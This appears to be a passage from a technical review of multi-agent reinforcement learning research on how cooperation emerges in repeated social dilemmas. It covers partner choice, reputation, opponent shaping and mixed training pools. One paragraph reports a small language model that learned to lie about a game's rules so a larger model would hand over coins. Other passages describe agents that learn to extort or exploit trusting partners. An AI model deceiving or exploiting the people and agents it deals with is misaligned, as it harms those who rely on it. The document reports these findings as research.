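*Best Response Shaping* (2024) notes that shared rewards in the repeated prisoner's dilemma produce constant cooperation instead of reciprocity, which can leave agents equally exposed to exploitation. The reward network that evolved in Cleanup may have the same weakness, because it treats other agents' rewards as rewarding and so gives an agent a reason to clean for free riders. Wang and colleagues' scores come from games within the training population, so they do not show whether the network has this weakness.

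Random groups partly solve this problem. With an accurate ranking, sorting just over one-sixth of the groups is enough here, so a designer can leave most groups random. Meeting defectors will help only if agents can see what their partners do, can respond within the game, and lose reward when others exploit them.

### When the matchmaker is gone

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that agents in these games do not normally have access to honest signals of cooperativeness. Their matchmaker got this signal from the training system's records. Their reward networks also relied on every player's exact reward, which outsiders can rarely obtain. Other forms of reward sharing have the same limitation.

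Some later methods have agents learn to judge each other instead. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents assign reputations to their neighbours, which change the rewards the neighbours learn from. Cooperators earned less than defectors at first, but came to earn more as the agents learned to assign suitable reputations. When the temptation to defect was higher, agents struggled to identify cooperators, and the cooperators died out.

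*Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) trains a reputation rule and a policy together, using only rewards from the game. Agents update a partner's reputation from their own dealings with it and from gossip, then use that reputation to decide how to act. The trainer doesn't have to define cooperativeness, but agents still have no past behavior by which to judge a newcomer that none of them has met or heard about.

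## Letting agents choose, keep or leave partners

Agents can do some of the sorting themselves if the designer lets them choose their partners or leave partners that defect. The best-studied rule for leaving is Out-for-Tat, in which an agent stays with a partner that cooperated and leaves one that defected.

Suppose half of a large population always cooperates, the other half always defects, and everyone starts with a random partner. The cooperators follow Out-for-Tat, so a pair lasts only if both members cooperate. All the others draw new partners at random from those who are free. With b = 3 and c = 1:

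| Round | Chance that a cooperator meets a cooperator | Chance that a defector meets one | Cooperator's total so far | Defector's total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 4.15 | 3.85 |

Cooperators that find each other stop searching, so defectors make up a growing share of the agents still looking for partners. The index of assortativity rises from zero to the required one-third in round 2, and by round 4 the cooperators have a higher total payoff than the defectors. In an episode of only two or three rounds, defectors would still have the higher total payoff.

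The option to leave also helps defectors, because they can escape punishment by moving on. *Repeated games with partner choice* (2025) finds in evolutionary simulations that average cooperation is still substantially higher when agents can leave, partly because of the assortment this creates.

### Choosing partners by their last action

*Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) showed that selfish learners can come to cooperate when they choose their partners. In each round, every agent sees what each of the others did in its latest game and picks one to play with. The chosen agent cannot refuse. Each payoff is 1 higher than the one used here, so mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 and mutual defection gives each 1.

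The agents use Q-learning: they estimate the long-run reward of each action in each situation and usually take the best one. One network learns whom to pick and another learns whether to cooperate. To explore, agents choose at random 10% of the time when picking a partner and 5% of the time when playing. When an agent plays, it sees only its partner's latest action, so tit-for-tat means copying that action, even if the partner took it against someone else.

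Averaged over 14 runs, training went through four phases:

1. At first, agents picked partners badly and nearly all of them learned to defect.
2. From about episode 2,500, they got better at picking partners that had just cooperated, mostly in order to exploit them.
3. From about episode 5,000, more agents learned tit-for-tat and exploitation fell. By episode 10,000, 90% of the chosen partners had cooperated in their previous game.
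4. After about 15,000 episodes, most games ended in mutual cooperation and most agents played tit-for-tat.

With random matching, the same learners quickly settled on defection and stayed there.

Adding 1 to every payoff may have made it easier for cooperation to start. Adding a constant changes nothing when all agents play equally often, but here popular agents play more games. An agent that is picked and exploited by a defector loses 1 under the original payoffs but nothing with the added 1, so extra games can never lower its total.

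The added 1 does not seem essential, though. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) used payoffs centred on zero, with a benefit five times the cost, and mutual cooperation still became common when agents could choose their partners.

### What agents need to know about each other

In a large population, agents usually don't know every other agent's last action. Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, first let each agent remember only what others had done to it. Less than 20% of games ended in mutual cooperation. The share rose above 40% when both players, not just the one that had chosen its partner, learned from each game whom to choose.

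When each game also had one randomly chosen observer, who remembered what both players did, mutual cooperation rose above 90% in a population of 30. With 50 agents it reached about 85%, and adding a second observer raised it above 90%. Agents that relied on their own experience kept choosing the same few partners, averaging 1.5 different ones per episode, compared with 4.26 when games had observers. Relying on so few partners is risky because any of them may change strategy.

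More information can also help defectors. Son and colleagues showed 32 agents the last one, five or ten actions of each possible partner. Cooperation ended at similar levels in all three cases, but it spread more slowly with longer histories. A long record helps defectors pick out partners that will not retaliate, because unconditional cooperators have almost no defections on their records, while tit-for-tat players have some.

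Mutual cooperation fell even more, to below 30%, when agents saw a partner's identity and only its last action. Son and colleagues suggest this is because an exploiter only has to learn to defect against the one agent it picks, while a popular cooperator has to learn a separate response to each of the many agents that pick it. When agents saw a partner's identity and its last five or ten actions, cooperation recovered to over 50%.

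### Agents that learn when to leave

Agents can also learn when to leave a partner. In *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Leung and Turrini, 2024), agents learned both tit-for-tat and Out-for-Tat (leaving a partner who defects) without the designer building in either rule. But the agents could still see what a new partner had last done to someone else.

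Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Defection at First Sight*, removed that information. Twenty agents play episodes of 20 rounds. Each partner gets a reward of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. After each round, either partner can end the partnership, and agents without a partner draw new ones at random. Each agent learns one policy for its first round with a partner and another for all later rounds.

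Most agents learned to defect against a new partner but stay with it. In later rounds, they cooperated and tended to leave partners that defected. After 5 million episodes, cooperation had reached about 75%. Under random matching, the same learners soon defected.

The opening defection, known as a hazing period, makes it less profitable to exploit one partner after another. If everyone cooperated with new partners, a defector that switched partners after each round would earn 5 per round. When everyone defects first, the defector earns 1 in its first round with a partner and 5 in the second if that partner is willing to cooperate. That averages 3 per round, the same as steady cooperation. In practice the defector would probably earn less, because agents in lasting partnerships are unavailable and many of the free agents are defectors.

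Hazing works only if one player then forgives the other's defection. Two tit-for-tat players that both defect in the first round will keep defecting until one of them makes an exploratory move. This may be why the population ended up as a mixture of tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators.

When the agents could learn a separate policy for the second round too, most defected in both opening rounds, and cooperation reached only about 60% after 10 million episodes. Longer hazing deters exploiters more but wastes more rounds. Hazing could also drive away cooperative outsiders, since an agent trained this way would probably defect against a new partner, and a person who follows Out-for-Tat would then leave.

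### How staying or switching changes what the gradient rewards

The experiments so far used Q-learning. For policy gradient, Russell and colleagues, who proved that random matching leads to pure defection, also worked out when partner choice can prevent it. Each agent's policy is again a single number x, its probability of cooperating. A learner draws a partner from the population, plays a round, and then keeps or replaces the partner according to one of four fixed rules:

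- Out-for-Tat: keep the partner only if both cooperated.
- Reverse Out-for-Tat: keep the partner only if both defected.
- Always stay.
- Always switch.

Take an episode of two rounds, and let m be the average cooperation rate in the population and V the variance of the rates. Under Out-for-Tat, a learner that defects in the first round always gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability m on average. If the learner cooperates, a partner with cooperation rate y stays with probability y. The chance that the learner's next partner cooperates is then the average of

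y² + (1 − y)m,

which works out as m + V. More cooperative partners are more likely to stay, and this selection matters more when partners differ more.

Cooperating in the first round is therefore worth bV in the second. But the policy is the same number in both rounds, so a learner that raises x pays the cost c in both, and cooperating in the second round brings no later benefit. The policy changes at the rate

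2α(bV − 2c) x²(1 − x)²,

where α is the learning rate. Cooperation grows when bV exceeds 2c. If V is zero, the formula reduces to the one for random matching.

Reverse Out-for-Tat gives the same result. A learner that cooperates always gets a new partner, while one that defects tends to keep a partner that defects. A defector's next partner therefore cooperates with probability m − V, which is again V lower than for a cooperator. The rules "always stay" and "always switch" are the fixed-partner and random-matching cases from earlier, in which x always falls.

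With b = 15 and c = 1, two populations with the same average cooperation rate move in opposite directions:

| Cooperation rates of the two halves | Variance V | bV − 2c | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.4 | Rises |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.01 | −1.85 | Falls |

The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed one quarter, so the two-round condition requires b to be greater than 8c. Russell and colleagues' text gives the weaker bound b > 4c, which would be right if the learner incurred the cost in only one of the two rounds. In practice the threshold is slightly above 8c, because a variance of exactly one quarter requires half the agents to always cooperate and the other half to never cooperate, and policies at those extremes no longer change.

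Rising cooperation can also reduce the variance it depends on. Russell and colleagues prove that when a population starts above the threshold, cooperation rises but stops short of 100%. In the example with rates of 0.1 and 0.9, the rise stops when V has fallen to 2/15. At that point the two halves cooperate at rates of about 0.21 and 0.94, so the average has risen only from 0.50 to 0.57. This calculation leaves out the randomness of learning, which can create new variance.

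### Longer episodes

In a longer episode, a good partner can stay for many rounds. From Russell and colleagues' proof, cooperation is certain to grow in an episode of H rounds if

(H − 1)(bV − c) > c.

With V = 0.16 and c = 1, b must exceed 12.5 in a two-round episode but only about 6.9 in a ten-round episode. The true requirement is even lower, because the proof includes only the round immediately after each choice.

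With b = 3 and c = 1, as in earlier examples, partner choice can never make cooperation grow in two rounds, since bV is at most 0.75. In long episodes the answer depends on the learner. Suppose half the population cooperates 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time. Adding up the effects on all later partners gives the net gain from one more cooperative act in the middle of a long episode:

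| Rule | Learner that cooperates 10% of the time | Learner that cooperates 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Out-for-Tat | −0.47 | +0.59 |
| Reverse Out-for-Tat | +0.59 | −0.47 |

Under Out-for-Tat, a learner that usually cooperates can keep a good partner for a long time, while one that usually defects will soon lose it, so the rule pushes the two halves further apart. Reverse Out-for-Tat pushes them together, which reduces the variance. It might help get defectors to cooperate, but it looks like a poor way to sustain cooperation.

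The model assumes that new partners always come from the whole population. In a real training run, cooperators pair off and become unavailable, as in the table at the start of this section. This makes losing a good partner worse for an agent, but it also makes it harder for a lone cooperator to find one.

### Keeping the population varied

Partner choice depends on V, the variance between agents. If every agent cooperates half the time, individual actions vary a great deal but V is zero, so keeping a partner because it happened to cooperate is no better than drawing a new one. A population that converges early therefore loses the variance that makes partner choice work, even if it converges on fairly frequent cooperation.

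Learning can restore some variance. In one set of simulations, Russell and colleagues used b = 3, c = 0.1 and 1,000 agents whose cooperation rates had an initial variance of 0.05. Although bV was then only 0.15, below the required 0.2, both Out-for-Tat and its reverse produced a cluster of cooperators and a cluster of defectors. The agents' policies drift apart because they have different experiences by chance. When all the agents started with a cooperation rate of exactly 0.5, raising the learning rate was enough to produce a cooperative cluster.

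In Anastassacos and colleagues' experiments, more exploration sped up the early phases but left the population less cooperative in the end. With too little exploration, the agents never reached cooperation, even in runs twice as long. Leung and colleagues found similar results. With less exploration, cooperation began to rise sharply after 25,000 episodes instead of 12,500, and with more exploration it stayed below 80%.

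A designer can preserve the variance by starting agents from different policies, giving them different learning rates, and allowing partner choice from the first episode instead of adding it after the agents have settled. Exploration can start high and fall once cooperation is common. The designer should also log V alongside average cooperation, because a falling V is a sign that partner choice is about to stop working.

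### Fixed and changing networks

On a fixed network, agents meet only their neighbours and cannot choose partners. Son and colleagues put 32 Q-learners on 300 networks of three kinds and matched each agent with randomly chosen neighbours. Denser networks led to more defection. In networks where each possible link existed with the same probability, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once that probability exceeded 0.2. An agent with many neighbours rarely meets the same one twice in a row, so it has less incentive to account for how that neighbour will respond.

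Average path length, the average number of links separating two agents, also mattered. In one kind of network, rewiring some links created shortcuts without changing the average number of neighbours. Mutual defection stayed below 60% of games when the average path was longer than 3.5 links and could exceed 90% when it was shorter than 3. Son and colleagues conclude that defection spreads faster over short paths. But rewiring also breaks up groups in which all agents are neighbours, so path length may not be the only cause.

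*Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* (Russell, Nugent and Bara, 2026) studies networks that change much faster than behaviour does. The strength of the tie between two agents is the average of their cooperation rates, so it is 1 between two full cooperators, 0.5 between a cooperator and a defector, and 0 between two defectors. Agents move towards their neighbours' strategies, and more strongly towards those of neighbours with higher payoffs, rather than learning from their own rewards.

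If a share w of the population cooperates and the rest defect, cooperators initially earn more than defectors when w exceeds c/(b − c). With c = 1, this threshold is a quarter of the population if b = 5 and half if b = 3. Once all agents behave nearly alike, slightly more cooperative ones earn more only if b exceeds 3c.

Variety in strategies also matters when agents can choose their partners. Without noise, agents that imitate each other converge on a single strategy, which can never be more cooperative than the most cooperative agent at the start. When Russell, Nugent and Bara added small random changes to each agent's strategy, with b = 4 and c = 1, the strategies first became nearly the same and then drifted towards cooperation. On a network where everyone had equal ties to everyone else, the same noise led to defection.

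These results depend on adding up payoffs over all of an agent's ties. Defectors have no ties to each other, so they play only with cooperators and receive the full benefit b in every game. Cooperators earn less per game but more in total because their stronger ties mean they play more games. If agents imitated whoever had the highest average payoff per game, they would imitate defectors. A designer who lets agents choose partners and then copies high scorers also has to choose between total and average reward, and using the average per game could cancel the advantage of being a popular partner.

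### Who is left without partners

Partner choice is meant to leave defectors with worse partners, and it usually does. In Anastassacos and colleagues' design, a defector always gets at least one game a round, because the agent it picks cannot refuse. In one run from *Defection at First Sight*, the cooperators had all paired up by episode 5 million, and the remaining defectors could only exploit each other. Defectors in that position have little chance of learning to cooperate, because when one tries, its partner exploits it, which reinforces defection. Reserving some games for random pairs would let them learn that cooperation can be rewarding.

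Agents that punish defectors can lose partners too. When a tit-for-tat player defects against a defector, the others see only that it defected, and fewer of them pick it in the next round. In Anastassacos and colleagues' third phase, unconditional cooperators therefore earned the most, although they depended on tit-for-tat players to limit exploitation. Showing agents what a partner was responding to, as well as what it did, might solve this. A longer list of the partner's actions would not, because it helps exploiters avoid the agents that punish them.

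If agents can also refuse partners, they may all stop interacting. In *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues found that most of their simulated populations evolved almost full cooperation. But when agents tolerated few defections, or when refusal and isolation reduced their payoffs only slightly, some populations evolved into what the researchers call "wallflower ecologies", in which nobody played with anybody. To prevent this, a designer can penalize agents for sitting out a round or let them return to a partner after a single defection.

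The usual measure of success, the share of games that end in mutual cooperation, can hide exclusion because excluded agents play so few games. Suppose 40 agents play ten games each in an episode and another ten play only one each. The excluded agents are a fifth of the population but account for only 2.4% of all appearances. Logging each agent's number of games and total reward would reveal them.

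Cooperators can also be excluded if other agents judge them by appearance. *Statistical discrimination in learning agents* (2021) models agents that choose partners by visible attributes alone, and others that also watch everyone's games and choose only cooperators. Agents of the first kind will avoid a cooperator that looks like the defectors they have met. Watching games can correct this mistake, but only if another agent plays with that cooperator.

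## Training against a mixed pool of unlabelled partners

An agent that cannot leave a defector can still stop cooperating with it. This creates assortment even under random matching. Suppose half of a large pool plays tit-for-tat, the other half always defects, and each pair plays 100 rounds. With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent entering the pool earns:

| Its strategy | Against tit-for-tat | Against a constant defector | Average |
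|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 200 | −1 | 99.5 |
| Always cooperate | 200 | −100 | 50 |
| Always defect | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

Everyone meets the same mix of partners, but tit-for-tat players receive cooperation in half of their rounds and defectors in one round in 200. The index of assortativity, the slope described earlier, is about 0.98, far above the required one-third. Tit-for-tat earns more than constant defection once it makes up about 0.5% of the pool.

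The reward for cooperating also arrives within the same game, so policy gradient can respond to it. But newly initialised learners hardly reciprocate, so cooperating isn't worthwhile in a pool made up only of learners. A designer can change that by adding other kinds of partner.

### Half learners, half random strategies

Weis and colleagues trained learners against a mixed pool in the experiment mentioned earlier, a 100-round dilemma with b = 2 and c = 1. Each learner is a small recurrent network that reads everything both players have done so far in the episode. Half its partners are other learners, and the other half are unlabelled fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, all chosen at random between 0 and 1.

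In the long run, constant cooperation earns more than constant defection against only about 7% of these fixed strategies, so an agent that had to choose one in advance would choose defection. The pool therefore works by rewarding agents that find out how their current partner behaves and adjust to it, not by supplying many partners like tit-for-tat.

Weis and colleagues used both advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy-gradient method, and their own algorithm, predictive policy improvement (PPI). In PPI, the network learns to predict future moves and rewards, simulates 15 rounds ahead for each possible action, and shifts towards the actions with better simulated results. With both algorithms, the learners came to cooperate with each other, on average over ten runs.

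Weis and colleagues then removed one ingredient at a time. In one version, they told each agent at the start of an episode either that its partner was another learner or, if the partner was fixed, the partner's exact probabilities. In the other, learners met only each other. Both versions ended in mutual defection. The second comparison is slightly less clean for PPI, because they also changed that algorithm's pretraining data from games between random strategies to purely random moves.

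### From adaptation to cooperation

Weis and colleagues propose that practice against mostly unresponsive strategies leads two learners to cooperate with each other through three linked steps. They tested each step separately.

An agent trained only against the fixed strategies learned to work out what its partner was doing and reach a good response within the episode. Its weights did not change during the episode, but it adapted because the history it read kept growing. Researchers call this in-context learning.

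An agent that adapts can be extorted: its partner can play so that cooperating is the agent's best response, while keeping most of the gains for itself. With b = 3 and c = 1, an extorter could never cooperate after the adaptive agent defects and cooperate 60% of the time after it cooperates. In the long run, always cooperating against this extorter earns 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8 a round and always defecting earns nothing, so the adaptive agent learns to cooperate. The extorter then earns 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 a round, more than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation.

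To test this step, Weis and colleagues froze the adaptive agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort, earning about 0.9 a round with PPI and about 1.25 with A2C, in a game where mutual cooperation gives each player 1. They suspect the A2C agent had found a complicated trick that worked on its particular opponent, since its behaviour was much less regular.

In the last step, two extorting agents meet, and each faces a partner whose cooperation depends on its own. In the example, one more cooperative act takes 1 from an agent's payoff and returns 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, so both gain by cooperating more. Two PPI agents that had learned to extort switched to cooperating when trained against each other. Two A2C agents also began to cooperate more, but in some runs they later returned to mutual defection.

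In the mixed pool, the fixed partners force every learner to keep adapting, which also keeps it responsive to pressure from other learners. Without labels, a learner cannot adapt to the fixed partners while ignoring the other learners. Labels would let the network develop a separate policy for other learners, and that part of its training would then be no different from training among learners alone.

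This explanation fits both failed versions, but designers still don't know the smallest useful share of fixed strategies, because Weis and colleagues tried only an even split between learners and fixed strategies. Their labels were also complete and always correct. Labels that were sometimes wrong might do less damage, since an agent that relied on them would sometimes defect against a partner that retaliates.

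### Learning-aware methods

The idea of shaping a partner's learning goes back to Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, usually shortened to LOLA. Write V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for the first player's expected reward when the two policies have parameters θ₁ and θ₂. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to raise this quantity with θ₂ held constant. A LOLA learner instead raises

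V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the gradient step that the partner is about to take. That step depends on how the first player behaves, so the update now favours behaviour that teaches the partner to cooperate.

In the repeated dilemma, mutual cooperation gave −1 a round and mutual defection gave −2. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, while pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98. The LOLA learners' play matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for the ordinary learners.

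LOLA needs the partner's parameters, or at least a model of them. It also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption makes the method inconsistent when the partner is any other kind of learner, including another LOLA learner.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, trained agents without access to their partners' parameters or an assumption about how those partners learn. Each long episode contained many games, during which ordinary partners updated their weights, so the agents could see how their own behaviour affected what a partner learned. The agents learned to extort ordinary learners, but when two of the extorting agents were trained together, they learned to cooperate.

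A pool of only learning-aware agents could not escape mutual defection, because no agent could observe another learning. When the pool also included ordinary learners, the agents learned to cooperate, again without labels. Weis and colleagues later used one network for both roles, which adapts quickly within an episode and learns slowly between episodes.

Meulemans and colleagues also propose an explanation for why LOLA works. When a LOLA agent looks only a few steps ahead, its simulated partner stays close to the real one, which is itself trying to extort, and the two end up cooperating. When the agent looks many steps ahead, the simulated partner becomes an ordinary learner, and both players then try to extort each other and earn little.

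Agents can learn to cooperate with their own kind while exploiting everyone else. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the update rule, the procedure by which an agent changes its policy after each match. At first, 40% of the training was self-play, 40% was against ordinary learners, and the rest was against agents that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. Later they added opponents trained to exploit the rule.

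Two agents using the finished rule cooperated in 99.8% of their final rounds, and agents whose rules came from separate training runs did about as well. Against an ordinary learner, the agent ended up cooperating in 16.4% of rounds while its partner cooperated in 92.9%. The cooperation between copies is less surprising given that, in self-play, Lee and colleagues gave each copy the average of their two rewards, which removes the conflict of interest.

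### Advantage Alignment in language models

The computation LOLA requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, so it cannot be used for large language models. Piche and colleagues therefore used Advantage Alignment, the update described earlier, which weights the partner's advantage by the agent's own recent advantages. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, and half of its training opponents were saved earlier versions of itself.

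The trained agents averaged 2.96 points a round, out of a possible 3, in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma whose moves were called A and B so that the model would not recognise the game. When Piche and colleagues removed the Advantage Alignment term but kept the stored opponents, the average was 1.0, the payoff for constant defection.

The bargaining game without messages was harder. Two players divide hats, books and balls, and each knows what every item is worth to both of them. The highest average score the two can reach is about 128 a round.

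| First player | Second player | First earns | Second earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 109.8 | 109.8 |
| Advantage Alignment | Always cooperates | 134 | 102.7 |
| Advantage Alignment | Always defects | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| Always cooperates | Always defects | 68.3 | 141.7 |
| Always defects | Always defects | 82.5 | 82.5 |

The trained agents lose little to defectors, but they take advantage of partners that always cooperate. Results also differ between runs in ways the averages don't show. In the coin game with messages, the average of 41.6 given earlier includes two runs in which the agents turned greedy. The other six runs averaged about 46.

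The stored versions were necessary only in the bargaining game without messages, where a test with three runs gave 111.4 with them and 82.7 without. In the coin game, removing them made almost no difference.

Stored versions on their own failed even though they were varied and unlabelled, like the opponents in Weis and colleagues' study. The likely reason is that earlier versions of a model that is becoming greedy are mostly greedy themselves, while Weis and colleagues' random strategies cover the whole range of responses, including some that reward cooperation. The games with stored versions also lasted ten rounds instead of a hundred, which left less time to learn about a partner and use that knowledge.

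Models without this training were easy to exploit. Piche and colleagues trained a small model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to reason only briefly. The models played the coin game, in which a hand of rock, paper or scissors decides which player values the coins more. The small model learned to misstate the rules, claiming that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted the claim and gave up the coins.

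It is unclear how well Advantage Alignment works on models other than Qwen. With the settings chosen for Qwen, all three runs on Olmo 3 broke down into malformed text. Lee and colleagues also failed to reproduce the published results of the original version for small networks, and left that version out of their comparison.

### Varying what partners want

Two designs from 2020 varied the agents' motives instead of their strategies. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) began with a pool like the one in the opening table, half tit-for-tat players and half constant defectors. An agent trained against such a pool will learn to follow its partner's lead, but selfish learners don't get that experience from each other if they all become defectors. Economists had found a related effect in 1982. Players in a dilemma of fixed length will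 often cooperate if each thinks the other might be playing tit-for-tat.

Baker created the uncertainty by randomising rewards. In each training episode, agents are randomly grouped and share reward within their group in random proportions. Each agent sees only a noisy version of these proportions and knows how noisy it is. An agent that cannot tell whether its partner shares its interests has to judge by what the partner does. The original selfish game, with no sharing and no noise, is one of the possible cases, so Baker could test the agents in it after training.

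In that test, agents trained without the randomisation always defected. Agents trained with it cooperated with each other and defected more against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator. Reciprocity never emerged when partners shared rewards equally and knew it. Differences in what the agents knew and practice against past versions of the agents were both crucial. When three agents took turns, most also learned to treat a new partner according to how it had behaved towards another agent.

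Baker's agents also formed coalitions. In a survival game with enough food for only two of the three agents, a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, so learning to cooperate with some partners included learning to exclude another.

In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave each of 30 agents a lasting preference about how reward should be divided, expressed as an angle. At 0° an agent wants all the reward for itself, at 45° it wants the others to earn as much as it does, and at 90° it wants them to have everything. An agent loses reward when the actual division differs from its preferred one. Random groups of five played Cleanup and a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. Equality is measured on a scale from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1.

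| Population | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality | Harvest: total reward | Harvest: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 45° | 1 | 0.54 | 666 | 0.97 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 6 | 0.38 | 764 | 0.95 |
| All at 90° | 564 | 0.41 | 1,553 | 0.29 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,939 | 0.87 | 1,168 | 0.76 |

In the populations where every agent was an altruist, most agents did the work and a few collected the apples. McKee and colleagues conclude that variety prevents this specialisation and produces agents that can play more than one role. The last two rows are weaker evidence for variety itself than they appear, because those populations also differ in their average preference. McKee and colleagues did not train a population with everyone at 75°. They trained both uniform and varied populations only at an average of 45°, where variety made little difference to total reward.

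Their agents also kept their preferences in every test, so the results show how a group with varied motives behaves. Baker's results instead show how selfish agents behave after training with varied motives.

### Partners that never retaliate

Agents from these pools tend to cooperate with partners that would punish defection and exploit partners that wouldn't. Piche and colleagues' agents exploited constant cooperators, and Lee and colleagues' agents exploited ordinary learners. In Weis and colleagues' runs, learners mostly defected once they had recognised a fixed partner that did not behave like tit-for-tat. Defecting against these partners is a best response, so longer training won't remove it. It also falls short of broad cooperation, which would include cooperating with constant cooperators.

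Changing the pool can help, but even a small share of constant cooperators can make it worthwhile for an agent to test its partners by defecting. Suppose an agent's partner cooperates in the first round of 100 and is either a tit-for-tat player or a constant cooperator. The agent can test it by defecting in round 2, cooperating in round 3 and watching the response. With b = 3 and c = 1, the agent loses 2 points by testing a tit-for-tat player, and gains 98 by testing a constant cooperator and then defecting in every remaining round. Testing therefore raises the agent's expected reward if more than 2% of such partners are constant cooperators.

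In a ten-round game the limit is 20%. If the pool replaced tit-for-tat with players that never cooperate again after a single defection, the limit in the 100-round game would rise to two-thirds. Including some unforgiving partners could therefore make agents more careful with trusting ones, but the unforgiving partners would also punish honest mistakes heavily.

### Small games, artificial partners and recognisable text

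Weis and colleagues' result comes from one game with two players and two moves. Meulemans and colleagues used a somewhat more complex game, a two-player version of Cleanup in which agents can also freeze each other for a time. Agents trained in a mixed pool earned more than agents trained with earlier methods, divided the cleaning more evenly and attacked each other less. Ordinary learners would have learned this game too slowly from scratch, so Meulemans and colleagues had to handle them differently.

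In larger groups, an agent that stops contributing punishes everyone at once. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a form of Advantage Alignment for any number of players, which adds up the advantages of all the other players and multiplies the sum by the agent's own recent advantages. Every partner gets the same multiplier, so when the agent has recently done badly, the update favours actions that hurt cooperators as much as defectors. In a ten-agent donation game, the reputation method from *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* clearly outperformed LOLA, probably because it assesses each partner separately.

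The fixed strategies are also poor substitutes for human partners. Their moves depend only on the previous round and come with no explanation, and they respond to cooperation by defecting more as often as by defecting less. Training with them teaches an agent to watch its partner, but the agent may not learn to expect most of what humans do. Separate experiments test whether this variety helps agents coordinate with people.

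The absence of labels is the hardest condition to carry over to language models. In the matrix game, an agent can learn about its partner only from the partner's moves, but in a conversation, the wording of the first message may show whether the partner is a copy of the same model, another company's model, a script or a person. Agents that can tell effectively have a label before the first move, and the version of the experiment with labels ended in mutual defection. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between labelled and unlabelled partners with language models.

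A designer could check for the problem by training a classifier to guess a partner's type from its opening message alone. If the classifier does better than chance, the agents can probably tell the types apart too. One remedy is to have a single model rewrite all messages in the same style. Another is to prompt the learner's own base model to play the fixed strategies. However, when Piche and colleagues prompted a model to play tit-for-tat, it did so in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate reliably in either bargaining game.

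## When assortment produces cooperation only within the group

Agents that can tell their partners apart may learn to cooperate with some groups and defect against others. An agent that helps only its own group can still give and receive a lot of help, so average cooperation and the index of assortativity may both be high even if outsiders get nothing.

### Two groups and four strategies

Bilancini, Boncinelli and Tampieri (2024), in *Strategy assortativity and the evolution of parochialism*, modelled this problem. In the simplest version, a large population consists of two groups whose members carry visible markers. A group makes up a fixed share β of the population. Partners play the prisoner's dilemma once, and each player can look at its partner's marker before acting. This allows four strategies:

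| Strategy | Towards its own group | Towards the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Universal cooperation | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Parochialism | Cooperates | Defects |
| Anti-parochialism | Defects | Cooperates |
| General defection | Defects | Defects |

With probability p, a player meets someone who has the same strategy. Otherwise it meets a random member of the population. Within each group, strategies that earn more become more common.

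Two players have the same strategy if they would help the same groups. Parochial players from different groups therefore have different strategies, and they meet only at random.

### Why a parochial player beats a universal cooperator

When a parochial player and a universal cooperator from the same group each meet a partner with their own strategy, both receive b. Random partners see only the marker, which is the same for both players, so they help both equally often.

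Only their costs differ. The universal cooperator pays c in every game. If nobody outside the group has the parochial strategy, the parochial player pays c whenever it meets its own strategy, and in a share β of its random games. Its advantage is therefore

c(1 − p)(1 − β).

With c = 1 and p = 0.5, this is 0.15 per game in a group that makes up 70% of the population and 0.35 in a group that makes up 30%. If some members of the other group have the same strategy, the parochial player also saves c whenever it meets one of them.

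Players who cooperate only within their group have an advantage over universal cooperators for every p below 1. Stronger assortment makes this advantage smaller, and a larger benefit b does not change it. Universal cooperators die out in this model because nobody treats a player worse for refusing to help outsiders.

### When parochialism beats general defection

A parochial player earns b − c when it meets its own strategy, while a general defector earns nothing when it meets another defector. In random games, both receive the same help, but the parochial player pays c whenever its partner belongs to its own group. Parochialism therefore earns more when

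p(b − c) > (1 − p)βc,

which means that p must exceed

cβ/(b − (1 − β)c).

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is about 0.26 for the 70% group and 0.13 for the 30% group. The formula in Bilancini, Boncinelli and Tampieri's 2021 working paper has a wrong sign and would give 0.21 and 0.08. As a group approaches the whole population, its threshold approaches c/b, which is one-third here.

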